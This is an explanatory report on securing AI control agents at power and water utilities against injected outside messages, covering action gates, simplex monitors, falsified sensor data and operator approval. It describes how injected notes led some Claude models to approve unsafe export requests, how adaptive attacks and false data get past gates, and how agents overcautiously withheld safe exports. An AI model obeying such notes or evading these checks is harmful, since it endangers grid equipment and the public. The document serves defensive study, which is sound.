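The utility can check 52,416 requests in advance, but not every combination of them, because 26 units with 21 possible levels each have 21²⁶, or about 2 × 10³⁴, combinations in a single quarter-hour. The utility therefore also needs to check the physical effect of each change just before it happens.

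Unusual cases will come up, and someone designing the form will propose a field for remarks. This may be the greatest practical threat to a structured message. If the control agent's model reads the remarks, the sender can again write anything, and the limits on the other three fields don't stop an injection. CAISO's Genie already reads notes of this kind.

A list of reason codes meets most of the same need more safely. With eight codes, such as maintenance or a customer's request, the number of possible messages rises to 419,328, and software can still check them all. If the utility also wants remarks, it can store them where only people read them.

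Remarks withheld from an agent's language model also have to be kept from reaching one by another route. An engineer might paste a remark into an AI assistant to ask what it means. Rejected messages need the same care, because a parser may copy the offending text into an error log. If an agent later summarises that log for the control room, that text will reach a language model after all.

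## Checking an action before it reaches the equipment

A signed, correctly formatted request can still push a line past its limits. The utility's fifth question is whether the action is safe, and the control agent is a poor judge of that because a message may have misled it. An action gate is a check outside the agent that determines whether a proposed action goes ahead. It needs a way to test the action, control over the only route to the equipment, and a safe fallback for any action it blocks.

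The fallback is easy in the solar example because the present export limits can stay in force. It is harder for a water pump, where leaving everything as it is could empty or overflow the tank.

### Interlocks and safety systems

Engineers relied on such checks long before AI. An interlock keeps a machine from operating until a condition is met. For example, it may prevent a pump from starting while the inlet valve is shut. The interlock can be a mechanical block, an electrical circuit or a few lines of logic in a PLC. It does not read messages, so persuasive wording has no effect on it.

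A safety instrumented system acts later, once a measurement crosses its threshold. A separate float switch in the tank could cut power to the pump as the water nears the top, whatever the agent ordered. This protects the town from a misled agent only if the safety system has its own sensor and still works.

The Buncefield fuel depot in England had a safeguard like this in December 2005, but it did not work. *Buncefield*, the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major hazard sites, describes how a gauge stuck while a tank was filling with petrol. The operators' screen and three alarms all relied on that gauge, so one fault disabled them all. A separate high-level switch should have closed the pipeline valves, but nobody had fitted the padlock that kept its test lever in the working position. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped, and the vapour exploded,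 injuring over 40 people.

Attackers can also target the safety system itself. According to an indictment summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, hackers installed malware on the safety system of a refinery outside the United States in 2017. They meant it to disable the system while the plant appeared to run normally, but it caused a fault that triggered two automatic emergency shutdowns. A control agent should therefore have no means of changing a safety system. Stouffer and colleagues note that products combining control and safety functions must still meet IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems.

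Interlocks and safety systems cover conditions that engineers foresaw, usually for one machine or process. Neither would react if 2,000 homes each raised their exports by a permitted amount. A gate for export limits therefore has to calculate the combined effect on the whole district.

### The simplex architecture

Control engineers have a general design for using a component they do not fully trust. *GURU* (2026), which applies the design to AI agents, credits it to a 2001 paper by Sha. This simplex architecture has three parts, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains:

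- **A high-performance controller** does the job well but comes with no guarantee of safety. Here, that is the control agent.
- **A safe controller** is simple and well understood. It may only be able to halt the process or hold it steady.
- **A safety monitor** watches the system and switches to the safe controller when necessary.

Engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment. It suits language models because testing cannot cover every situation they will meet in use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using it alongside testing and verification for this reason.

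A utility could replace the agent's model every month without repeating the safety case if the safety guarantee comes from the monitor that checks the agent's actions. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions for this. One is that the agent has no other route to the equipment. Another concerns retries. Suppose the monitor wrongly approves 5% of unsafe proposals, and the agent tries a different one after each refusal. If the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten unsafe proposals gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 proposals it is 92%. This can happen without malice, since agents normally try again after a refusal.

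The gate can work out the full range of safe actions before it looks at any proposal. If it calculates that a district can take another 0.3 megawatts, a proposal for 0.4 megawatts fails however often the agent rewords or resubmits it. The calculation can still be wrong, but the agent can no longer improve its odds by asking repeatedly. The gate must also subtract what it has already granted, or two aggregators could each receive 0.2 megawatts of the same 0.3.

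### TwinGridShield

In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) built a gate of this kind for power grids. The agent can propose only four actions: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some customers, or do nothing. The gate checks that the command has the right form, then runs it on a digital twin, a computer model of the grid in its present state, to calculate where the power would flow. The gate blocks any command that would push a line or generator past its limit, cut off part of the grid, or leave too many customers without power. A person or a separately certified controller then receives a list of the limits the command would have broken.

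Rafy tested the gate on a small standard grid model with 14 connection points. A program stood in for a compromised agent and proposed an unsafe command in 421 of 500 trials. The test used no language model. A check on the form of the command let all 421 unsafe commands through, a filter for suspicious text let 210 through, and the gate let none through. The gate took less than half a millisecond in 95% of cases.

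The zero shows only that the software worked as Rafy intended, because the gate and the test used the same grid model to classify commands as unsafe. The more informative test gave the gate a slightly wrong model. In one version, the load readings were off by random amounts. In the other, every line could carry less power than the gate's records stated.

| Size of the error | Unsafe commands approved with wrong load readings | Unsafe commands approved with optimistic line ratings |
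|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Random errors in load partly cancel out, but optimistic ratings all make the gate more likely to approve a command. If the records give a line's capacity as 100 megawatts and it can carry only 80, the gate will approve any command that takes the flow to 90. A safety margin would help, but the gate would then refuse some safe commands. Rafy treats this trade-off as a policy choice for the operator.

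The tests covered one command at a time, so they left out sequences of commands that are harmful only in combination. They also did not cover outdated maps of the network or voltage limits. Voltage matters most for rooftop solar, because power exported from the panels raises the voltage in the surrounding streets.

### When the agent and the gate share false data

The records Rafy's gate used were inaccurate, but nobody had falsified them. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, considers deliberately falsified data. A utility has few sensors of its own on local lines, so software estimates the voltage at each point from those sensors' readings, load forecasts, and inverter reports that arrive through vendors' cloud systems and aggregators. The agent and the gate both rely on this estimate. If false inverter reports make the voltage look lower than it is, the agent proposes an unsafe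 increase and the gate approves it. Their agreement doesn't show that the increase is safe, because both relied on the same bad data, much as Buncefield's alarms all depended on the same stuck gauge.

Xia's remedy is to read a few customers' smart meters, whose readings reach the utility by a different route, and to repeat the calculation from there:

metered voltage + predicted rise ≤ limit

Engineers express voltage as a fraction of its normal value, so a limit of 1.05 means 5% above normal. Suppose the aggregator's request would raise the voltage by 0.011.

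| Source of the present voltage | Voltage now | Predicted rise | Voltage afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False estimate | 1.036 | 0.011 | 1.047 | Approve |
| Independent meter | 1.042 | 0.011 | 1.053 | Refuse |

Xia tested the idea on a simulated local network with 26 solar installations. One simulation stood in for the real grid and determined whether each request was safe. A second contained only what the utility would know. The 1,654 test cases were deliberately hard: every request brought the voltage close to its limit.

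An ordinary gate, with a digital twin and standard tests for bad data, would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests in the attack set if the data had been true. With false inverter data, it approved 95% of them. Xia's full gate approved 3.1%. It takes readings from four meters at the points where it predicts the largest rise. If the readings pass, it can carry out up to half of the request as a trial and compare the actual rise with the prediction. The table compares Xia's gate with simpler remedies.

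| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Digital twin and bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a safety margin of 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a safety margin of 1% | 22% | 100% |
| Asking the inverters for their voltage again | 94% | 3% |
| Checking whether meters roughly match the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Xia's full gate | 3.1% | 22% |

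The gate refused 22% of safe requests, all of which would have ended within 1% of the limit. Most of the refusals come from small errors in the meters. For example, if the true voltage is 1.037, a rise of 0.011 takes it to 1.048, which is safe. But if the meter reads 1.040, the predicted voltage is 1.051 and the gate refuses. This almost never happens further from the limit. More accurate meters would reduce the number of safe requests refused, but reading more meters increases it, because an error in any one of them can block a safe request. With sixteen meters, the gate approved only 0.2% of unsafe requests but refused 37% of safe ones.

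The safety margins fail for a mathematical reason. Wan and colleagues prove that when two states of the grid look alike to a gate but require different decisions, no rule can reliably block the unsafe action in one and allow the useful action in the other. If the readings are identical, a gate that allows the unsafe action at most 5% of the time can allow the useful action at most 5% of the time. A stricter rule allows fewer unsafe actions but also fewer useful ones. The limit is similar to the earlier result about an agent that cannot tell a genuine approval from an invented one. Another source of evidence can make the two states look different to the gate.

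In Xia's tests, adding the four meter readings to the software that estimates the voltage corrected only about a sixth of the error, because the software still gave weight to the false reports. A gate using this estimate approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for a gate that checked the readings directly, when both were tuned to refuse the same share of safe requests.

Reading a smart meter on demand takes minutes. That is acceptable for an export limit but much too slow for a protective relay.

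### Adapted attacks and wrong records

The 3.1% comes from attacks on the ordinary gate. Xia then gave the attacker each gate's full settings, but not the meter readings, and let it choose the attack most likely to succeed. The new gate at first approved 87% of unsafe requests. The meters were still accurate, but the gate had partly used the inverters' own reports to predict the rise. Xia changed it to predict the rise from the limits the utility had set, which fixed this weakness and made almost no difference in normal operation.

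After the change, attacks adapted to the gate still got 20% of unsafe requests through. Adding the meters to the voltage estimate let 78% through. Most of the unsafe requests that passed Xia's gate broke the limit only slightly. The gate approved 1.7% of the requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%. The attacker chose from a fixed set of methods, so one who devised new methods might get more requests through.

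Errors in the utility's records can lead a gate to approve unsafe requests even without an attacker. Local lines usually have three live wires, called phases, and records sometimes assign an inverter to the wrong one. With such errors, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and Xia's approved 12%. Xia's would have approved more without the trial step. The meters help less here because the utility uses the same records to determine which wire each meter measures. An engineer therefore has to check which records and calculations a second source of evidence shares with the first before relying on it.

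### Claude models as the proposing agent

Xia also replaced the agent with language models. In November 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 handled export requests and had tools to estimate voltages, predict the effect of a change and read meters. They could approve a request in full or in part, reject it, or pass it to a person.

With no gate, a simple script that trusted the estimate carried out every unsafe request when the data was false. The Claude models read meters in 89% to 100% of runs, although nothing required them to, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with false data broke the voltage limit.

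Xia then added a note from the aggregator stating that verification was not required, almost the same note as in the solar example. Each model received 29 unsafe requests with the note. Haiku fully approved two of them without checking any meters. Sonnet approved one after checking twelve meters, but all twelve were at the units making the request and none were where the voltage would rise most. Opus was unaffected. Three failures in 87 requests is a low rate, but the note was a single fixed sentence, and attackers who revise their messages usually succeed more often.

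When Xia applied the gate to the same decisions, it blocked all three. Across all conditions, it removed seven of the eight violations and added none. The remaining violation was a partial approval based on a wrong phase record. Putting the checking rules in the agents' instructions was less reliable. It prevented full approvals of unsafe requests under false data, but with wrong phase records, Sonnet's violations rose from one to four and Opus's from none to two. These increases are small enough that they could be due to chance.

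The models were cautious even in safe cases without an attack, releasing only 68% to 76% of the exports that aggregators requested, often by approving only part of a request. The trusting script with the gate behind it released 96%. A utility with a good gate might therefore get more solar power from a less cautious agent.

In a further trial, Haiku and Sonnet received the gate's own check as a tool. In half the runs they could ignore it, and in the other half the grid accepted only changes the tool had cleared. Haiku used the tool in 93% of the voluntary runs and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Out of 164 unsafe requests, Haiku had 10 violations when the tool was voluntary and 12 when it was compulsory, and Sonnet had 11 and 14. These differences could be due to chance. Nearly all the violations came from changes the tool had wrongly cleared, mostly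 because of wrong phase records, so reducing them required improving the tool.

A compulsory check is still worth having because a utility cannot be sure that its agent will keep checking voluntarily after a model update or an unusually persuasive message. A script that never used the tool caused 72 violations when the check was voluntary and none when it was compulsory. The requirement reduced the two Claude models' safe exports by only 5 and 2 percentage points.

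These trials used one family of models on one simulated network, and the attackers did not adapt to the agents' own checks.

### Whether operators have time to approve

Requests that a gate refuses have to go somewhere, and official advice is to keep a person involved when AI actively controls equipment. NRT-Bench's approval console applied fixed rules, so evidence on how people approve actions has to come from other sources.

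Control-room operators already divide their attention among alarms. An industry guideline recommends an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) found that about a third of 37 operator consoles in refineries and chemical plants met that recommendation. During a fault, alarms can arrive faster than a person can manage, which is called an alarm flood. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example.

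Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports a test in which professional operators needed between 19 and 26 seconds per alarm. A queue began to form at 30 alarms in ten minutes, or one every 20 seconds. If checking an export request properly takes two minutes, an agent that sends one request every ten minutes would take up a fifth of an operator's time. During an alarm flood, each check would take as long as handling about five alarms.

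Approval is weakest in an emergency, because the operator has little attention to spare just when the agent is likely to propose the most actions. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes how staff at the Milford Haven refinery faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before an explosion in 1994. It advises designers to set alarms so that operators have enough time to respond before the situation gets worse. Approvals could follow the same rule, with each request carrying a deadline based on the process. If nobody answered in time, the fallback would apply, because treating silence as consent would let an attacker get an action approved by keeping the operator busy.

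### What the approver sees

A person who sees only the false voltage estimate is no more able to catch the error than the ordinary gate. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that one valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and that the displays gave no overview of the process. For an export request, the screen should show the meter reading next to the estimate, along with the limit and the name of whoever asked for the change.

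A language model should not write those figures itself. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) presents an assistant for grid operators that was tested on a model of the Greek transmission network. In this assistant, ordinary software inserts every number with its unit and time, and blocks any action that changes something until an operator explicitly approves it. These rules held in all 590 runs and added 12 to 16 milliseconds per request. An operator can still click "approve" without understanding the request.

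Experiments suggest that people often miss an agent's deception. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recruited 303 people to do ordinary office and professional tasks with AI agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, participants chose the best candidate from a set of CVs, one of which contained hidden instructions to the agent. When asked afterwards, 8.6% of those who had seen only a general warning at the start said they had noticed something unusual, and 2.7% could describe the problem correctly. Among those who received an alert that interrupted their work when the agent's output was suspicious, the figures were 25.0% and 17.2%.

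Alerts worked best when people could easily check the agent's work. In a web-search task, the share of people who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% with the general warning to 50% with the interrupting alert. In an email task, where checking took more effort, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Many of the people who missed the attack said they trusted the agents more afterwards, some because the warnings made the system seem well protected.

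The comparison between warnings needs some caution because the paper gives two different sets of group sizes. Li and colleagues also report that technical experts did worse than other users, but with the general warning the rates were 6.8% against 9.6%, a difference of about two people in a group of 69. None of the tasks involved running a plant. The participants were paid volunteers from an online platform, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them.

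Other research gives a mixed picture of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output:

- *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people with a reliable but imperfect aid missed 55% of the events it failed to report, and followed its wrong advice nearly every time.
- *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found far less. Members of the US public switched to an AI system's wrong answer in 9% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often rejected advice that was correct.
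- *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs.
- *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra effort.

Experienced operators may therefore do better than Li and colleagues' volunteers, especially if checking is quick. The rates in the second study may also be low because participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI system's. For important changes, a control room could likewise ask the operator how much more solar power the district can take and only then show the agent's proposal, though doing this for every request would be too slow.

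Human review is best reserved for decisions where an operator can gather new evidence, such as by phoning the aggregator's engineer or sending a crew to inspect a line. Most of the safe requests that Xia's gate refuses would be poor candidates for review, because an operator with no new information can only guess whether the meter is slightly wrong. Operators who get used to overruling the gate in these cases may also overrule it during an attack. The utility could instead let these refusals stand and allow the aggregator to ask again for less.

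### Records of each decision

Operators and investigators need to know why a gate approved or refused a command. Rafy's gate records the state of the grid, the command, the decision and the reason. It adds a hash, a short code calculated from the record and the previous record's hash. If someone alters an old record, the later codes no longer match, and a comparison with a trusted copy reveals the change. In a test, Rafy altered one stored decision and the software detected it.

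A chained log protects records from later changes, but if the inverter data were false, it would preserve a false voltage and an approval that looked reasonable. Xia therefore labels each reading with its source so that an investigator can see whether the agent and the gate relied on the same data. Unless the utility also keeps what the model read, the investigator can learn from the log why the gate approved a change but not why the agent proposed it.

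Refusals can also serve as an early warning. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice from language models, records the first check that each proposal fails. If an agent that rarely proposes commands that would break a voltage limit suddenly proposes ten in an afternoon, someone should read its recent messages, even though the gate stopped every command.

### Return to manual control

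Someone will eventually have to switch the agent off, and the process must then be in a state that people can still manage. Wan and colleagues include this in their definition of a permitted action, which must keep the system within its limits and leave the fallback workable. Suppose an operator needs 40 minutes to reach a pumping station and start the pump by hand. The gate should reject a command to stop the pump if the tank could then run dry in less than 40 minutes, and in practice it should require a longer margin.

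Operators also have to remember how to take over. Automation weakens their skills through disuse and leaves them to watch passively, which *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* notes people do poorly. HSE's advice on alarms adds that operators who move to a central control room can lose their hands-on overview of the plant. A control agent could worsen both problems by taking over the routine decisions from which operators learn how the system behaves. Regular shifts with the agent switched off would keep operators in practice and show whether manual control still works.

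Operators should agree in advance on when to switch to manual control. HSE's list of failings at Milford Haven includes attempts to keep a unit running when it should have been shut down. At Buncefield, control-room staff had little control over the flow or timing of fuel from two of the three pipelines supplying the site. A plan for manual control therefore has to give operators the physical means to act as well as permission.

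Switching off the agent does not correct false data. An operator who takes over the solar district will see the same voltage estimate that misled the agent, so the meter check should stay on for manual commands. An operator may need to bypass the check in an emergency, and the log should then record who did so and which readings they had.

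## Whether control agents should accept natural language from outside

A utility with a strict parser and a good action gate still has to decide whether its control agent may read another organisation's prose at all. There are three main positions:

1. Never. The agent receives only structured messages, and people deal with everything else.
2. Only at one remove. A translator turns the text into fields, or a separate agent with no authority over equipment reads it.
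3. Yes, within limits. The agent reads the text itself and verifies the claims in it, and a gate checks whatever the agent then tries to do.

Most of the people quoted below were writing about office assistants or water-sector agents in general. Hardly any were writing about messages between two utilities' agents, so the arguments need some adapting.

### Who is on each side

The standards and guidance closest to the first position do not go as far as banning natural language from outside. IEC 62443 requires that a control system be able to block person-to-person messages from outside, but this requirement does not forbid messages between programs. Language-theoretic security favours the simplest format that is sufficient for the task. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs that push data out of operational technology (OT) and give AI systems no standing access to OT, but they do not forbid outside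 text.

Bochman (2026), of the consultancy West Yost and formerly Idaho National Laboratory, thinks in *AI Guardrails #4* that only the best-resourced water utilities should even consider trying agents in or near operations, and that the other 99% should wait and watch. Utilities that wait would have no control agent for an outsider to mislead. Part of Bochman's concern is that, even without an attacker, an authorised agent can drift, hallucinate or optimise for the wrong thing, and ordinary security monitoring would not register any of this as an anomaly.

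The second position has working prototypes. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues built their translator for personal assistants. In the water sector, Tian and colleagues had one agent turn public weather warnings into fields for another agent that advises on pumps. The advising agent has some authority over equipment, though, because no person has to approve its advice.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make the best argument for the third position. They argue that a defence that cuts an agent off from outside content makes it ignore genuine approvals as well as forged ones. They propose a layered design in which the model judges whether an action is appropriate and a separate system checks the claims against the facts. Abdelnabi also worked on the translator, which is compatible with this criticism of isolation because a translator suits tasks whose fields can be listed in advance, and the criticism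 concerns the remaining tasks.

Industry supporters of agents mostly want them for analysis. Water Today presents the software vendor Xylem Vue's approach, in which agents compare parts of a water network and write regular reports, while people govern critical actions. *From chatbots to agents*, by the Dutch water institute KWR, describes an Amazon Web Services prototype whose agents monitor a contamination event and propose ways to isolate the affected pipes. CAISO's Genie already reads notes from other companies, but it too only advises.

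In *Making waves*, published in the journal *Water Research*, Xu, Fan and colleagues see a use for agents in wastewater plants, where experts are scarce, systems are fragmented and staff mostly react to problems. Tian and colleagues cite a later article in the same journal, by Wang and colleagues, on the risks that emerge when regulation does not match the automation of water treatment by agents like OpenClaw. Both articles concern whether to use agents at all, which leaves utilities largely to decide for themselves whether agents should accept outside messages.

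### Spoken instructions between control rooms

Control rooms already use some natural language. For example, an operator can telephone a power station and tell the staff to reduce output. But the power industry has spent years restricting how its operators speak to one another, so forbidding agents from doing something similar may be less inconsistent than it seems.

After the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, the official inquiry recommended tighter communications protocols, especially for alerts and emergencies. The current rule is the standard COM-002-4, NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols*, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved in an order, FERC (2015). It covers operating instructions, which are commands from real-time operators to change or preserve the state of grid equipment. For a spoken instruction from one person to another, it requires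 three-part communication:

1. The issuer gives the instruction, such as "reduce unit 2 to 150 megawatts".
2. The receiver repeats it, not necessarily word for word, or asks to hear it again.
3. The issuer confirms a correct reply and reissues the instruction after an incorrect one. If no reply comes, or the receiver does not understand, the issuer has to try something else.

The standard restricts vocabulary too. Operators must use English unless they agree otherwise, and companies must specify names for the equipment where their transmission systems meet and a format for stating times. Operators must be trained before they issue or receive their first instruction, and the companies that issue instructions must assess their staff at least once a year. Auditors look mainly at this training and assessment in normal conditions, but in an emergency a single failure to use the procedure breaks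 the rule.

Many companies doubted that the procedure should be required for routine operations, according to NERC's *Consideration of Comments* on one draft. One commenter warned that repeating an instruction could make a tenuous situation worse (NERC, 2013). NERC replied that a misunderstanding does the most harm when the grid is already in trouble.

In 2026, NERC and its regional bodies added operating instructions to the risks they prioritize in audits. Texas RE's *2026 CMEP IP Update* describes the risk as insufficient or ineffective use of such instructions, and ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter March 2026* (2026) links the change to observed system conditions. Even trained people with an agreed procedure apparently still have trouble using these instructions well.

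### What repeating back can catch

Three-part communication compares what the receiver understood with what the issuer meant. It works well against slips and badly against everything else.

| What goes wrong | Does repeating back catch it? |
|---|---|
| The receiver hears 50 megawatts instead of 15 | Yes, if the issuer listens to the reply |
| The issuer names the wrong line by mistake | Often, because the issuer hears the name again |
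| The instruction never arrives | Yes, because no reply comes |
| The issuer relies on a false reading | No, because the reply matches what the issuer meant |
| An impostor gives the instruction | No, because the impostor confirms it |
| A genuine operator passes on an impostor's request | No, because the operator believes it |

The procedure doesn't check the issuer's intention against the state of the grid. An intruder who wants a line overloaded will hear a correct reply and confirm it, and so will an honest operator whose screen shows the wrong load. With AI agents, the reply could help the attacker by revealing whether the agent understood the message as the attacker hoped.

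Control rooms have to establish identity and authority by other means. The switching procedure in *Communications*, from the Washington State public utility SnoPUD, requires staff to identify themselves and make sure they know who is on the line. Repeating the message back is a separate step. A companion standard that FERC approved in the same order requires each transmission operator to have a way of talking to its neighbours, and a backup that uses different infrastructure. The backup is for when the first route fails, but an operator who doubts a call could also use it to ring back.

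A transmission company asked FERC to confirm that one transmission operator cannot give another an operating instruction. FERC declined to rule because the communication standards cover how operators communicate, while other standards cover who may instruct whom. The utility's five questions about the aggregator's message also separate how a message is communicated from whether its sender may give instructions.

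Three-part communication between agents is still useful for catching accidental errors, for example when an aggregator checks the form that the utility's translator has filled in. But the current rule would probably not require it. The rule defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, and it requires the receiver to repeat the instruction only when one person speaks it to another, so a written instruction to a single receiver needs no repeat.

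That gap may soon matter more. PJM (2026), a large grid operator in the eastern United States, lists a newly proposed NERC standard for computational loads, such as data centres, that covers operating instructions and responses to them. Some of those sites may use software like Emerald AI's to respond.

The telephone is a weaker precedent for the third position than it first appears. Operators can talk freely while they work out what to do, because discussing general information or possible options does not count as an operating instruction. The restrictions begin when someone gives a command. A similar rule for agents would allow prose in discussion and require a fixed form for anything that changes equipment.

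### Testing the case for a ban

The argument for banning natural language from outside rests on the premise that nobody can rule out prompt injection, which the evidence supports for any language model that reads free text. However, a ban does not prevent false claims. An intruder who has stolen an approval number can still enter it in a form, and the theorem about two indistinguishable afternoons applies to form fields as well as to free text. A ban does stop attackers from wording a request persuasively and rewording it after a refusal. That is a large gain, because in the email tests by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian the attacker's first message often succeeded, and revision raised the success rate further.

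The next premise is that physical harm may be irreversible, which depends on the action. The utility can restore an export limit after 15 minutes if the higher limit hasn't damaged a line, but nobody can put sewage back into a tank that has overflowed. The premise therefore justifies restricting what the agent may do. It is a much weaker reason to stop an agent that doesn't control equipment from reading outside messages, though such an agent could still mislead the person it advises.

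Structured messages suffice for routine exchange, as utilities and aggregators already show, but a complete ban on natural language from outside also assumes that a person will be free to handle the exceptions. At a small water utility at night, that person may be one operator on call. Operators facing an alarm flood have little time to read prose from anyone. Supporters of a ban can fairly answer that people already handle the exceptions, so a ban would make nothing worse.

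### Testing the two alternatives

The second position assumes that an agent with no authority over equipment can do no harm by reading, which is true only if something limits what the agent passes on. If the agent writes a prose summary, an attacker's claim reaches the control agent as a message from a trusted agent, as happened with the web-browsing agents that Triedman and colleagues tested.

Tian and colleagues avoid much of this because their first agent passes on only a few fields. But to reduce computation, their system stores the second agent's advice and reuses it until a new warning arrives, so one misread warning could affect the pump settings for hours. The final check against measured rainfall and water levels would limit the damage.

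They also tried four language models and found no statistically significant difference in how well the system controlled the drains. Ten storms are too few to show that the models are equally good, but the result fits their view that a well-designed workflow can make up for a weaker model. The result offers little evidence about false warnings, which they did not test.

Supporters of the third position assume that emergencies and new faults do not fit fixed fields, which is only partly true. The explanation often doesn't fit, but the requested action usually does. "Cut exports by 5 megawatts for 30 minutes" fits a form even if the reason is a fire beside a substation. Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault does take open-ended conversation, and a language model could help a great deal with that, but the diagnosis is advice that someone still has to turn into a command.

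Their second premise, that newer models often verify claims, has some support. The Claude models in Xia's trials had access to meters and usually checked them unprompted. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no way to check what the user had said. It recognised a false approval in an original email as an attack, but treated a forged approval in a revised version as the user's own words. A utility should therefore rely on verification only for claims that the agent can check against a trusted instrument or record.

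Gates can limit the harm from bad commands, but a message can also do harm by persuading an agent to send no command. If a false notice convinces the agent that a crew is working on a pump, the agent may leave the pump off while the tank drains, and the gate will have no command to block. The utility would need a monitor on the tank itself, as in the simplex architecture.

Good gates also need accurate records, independent meters and engineers to maintain them. The third position therefore requires the most work from a utility's staff, and Bochman's 99% are the utilities least likely to have the staff for it.

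### Tickets, manuals and device names

A utility can easily ban conversation with outside agents by refusing the connection, but banning all text that outsiders wrote is much harder. A maintenance ticket may quote a contractor's email. A control agent that summarises the alarm list reads alarm wording written by the vendor, and may also read inverter names typed by an installer.

The prototypes take in a good deal of natural language from outside. Besides the weather fields, the advising agent of Tian and colleagues reads descriptions of the drainage network, design codes, maintenance manuals and published research. The prototype KWR describes combines 13 open-source tools from three organisations, and a model normally chooses between tools by reading descriptions written by their developers. A utility may also buy an agent unintentionally. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some OT devices now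 come with AI built in and may need an internet connection, and they advise operators to negotiate the ability to switch these features off.

Banning natural-language messages from outside gives some protection even if outside text still reaches the agent through documents such as manuals, because attackers can't exploit those as quickly. An engineer can review a manual before the agent sees it, and the text then stays the same until the next edition. Someone who hides an instruction there gets one attempt and may wait months for a result. A live channel lets the attacker send a message, watch what happens and try again the same afternoon. Adaptive attacks work best with this quick feedback, which closing the live channel removes.

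The utility can also narrow the slower routes by replacing the installer's name for each inverter with its own number, and the vendor's alarm wording with codes. For the text that remains, it needs a list of every source that can enter the agent's context window and who can write to each. It would need the same list under the second and third positions, because a translator that handles direct messages doesn't cover text that arrives in a ticket.

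### Three messages

The positions differ more over some messages than others. Suppose that the utility receives these three, and that all three carry valid signatures.

| Message | Never | Only at one remove | Yes, within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aggregator asks for a limit of 5 kilowatts at 200 homes tomorrow morning | A parser checks the form | A translator fills in the form from the text | The agent reads the request and any note, checks the meters and proposes a limit |
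| An inverter maker warns that one model may overheat and should be switched off | An engineer reads the warning | A reading agent lists the affected units and an engineer decides | The agent checks the warning and switches units off in stages |
| A neighbouring utility has lost a line and asks for a 40-megawatt cut in demand within ten minutes | An operator takes the call | A reading agent shows the operator the request beside the measured flows | The agent checks the flows and makes the cut if the gate allows it |

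For the solar request, the first position is best. Prose adds nothing that the utility needs, a parser needs fewer resources than a translator and has fewer ways to fail, and a wrong refusal would lose only a morning's exports from 200 roofs. The gate still has to check the lines.

The inverter warning is a harder case because it is unusual, its details matter, and a delay could cause a fire. Switching the equipment off also carries risk. If 2,000 homes are exporting 5 kilowatts each, an agent that switched them all off in response to a false warning would remove 10 megawatts of supply at once. Doing it in stages would reduce the shock, but the warning could still be false. Overheating is also a matter of physical safety, and the December 2025 guidance would almost certainly not allow a language model to make that decision.

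The second position fits this case well. A reading agent can compare the model number with the utility's records and produce a list of affected homes in minutes, while an engineer telephones the maker on a number the utility already holds. Under a strict ban, the warning might go unread all weekend. The reading agent should be able to move messages up the queue but never remove them, because an agent with no power over equipment can still do harm by hiding a genuine warning.

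In the neighbour's emergency, both mistakes are expensive. Let *p* be the probability that the call is false, *F* the harm from acting on a false call and *T* the harm from ignoring a true one. Acting does less expected harm than waiting if *pF* is less than (1 − *p*)*T*, which means that

*p* < *T* / (*T* + *F*)

If ignoring a genuine call is ten times as harmful as obeying a false one, the utility should act unless it is more than about 91% sure that the call is false. The threshold in the earlier solar example was about 1%. This difference is the best argument for letting an agent respond to emergencies, and it is also why an attacker would fake one. If the utility becomes known for acting on unverified calls, it will receive more false ones, so the probability that a call is false will rise.

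Checking the call changes the calculation more than any choice of threshold. If the neighbour has lost a major line, the utility's meters should show a shift in the flows on its own connections within seconds. The operator can also ring back by the backup route and, if there is time, ask the reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide area and can issue instructions to utilities there.

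Very little of this needs the control agent to read prose. The two utilities could agree in advance on a short emergency form that gives the action, the amount and the duration, with a space for an explanation that only people see. If ten minutes is sometimes too short to reach an operator, they could agree that a form will trigger a small, reversible cut when the measured flows support the request. Ordinary software can apply that rule. An agent that reads prose could meanwhile help the operator understand the neighbour's account of the fault.

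Some emergencies don't show up on the meters, such as the earlier case of a crew beside a damaged cable. These reports should go to an operator, who can at least call the crew, because the agent can't confirm them by reading the message more carefully or by using the gate's model of the grid.
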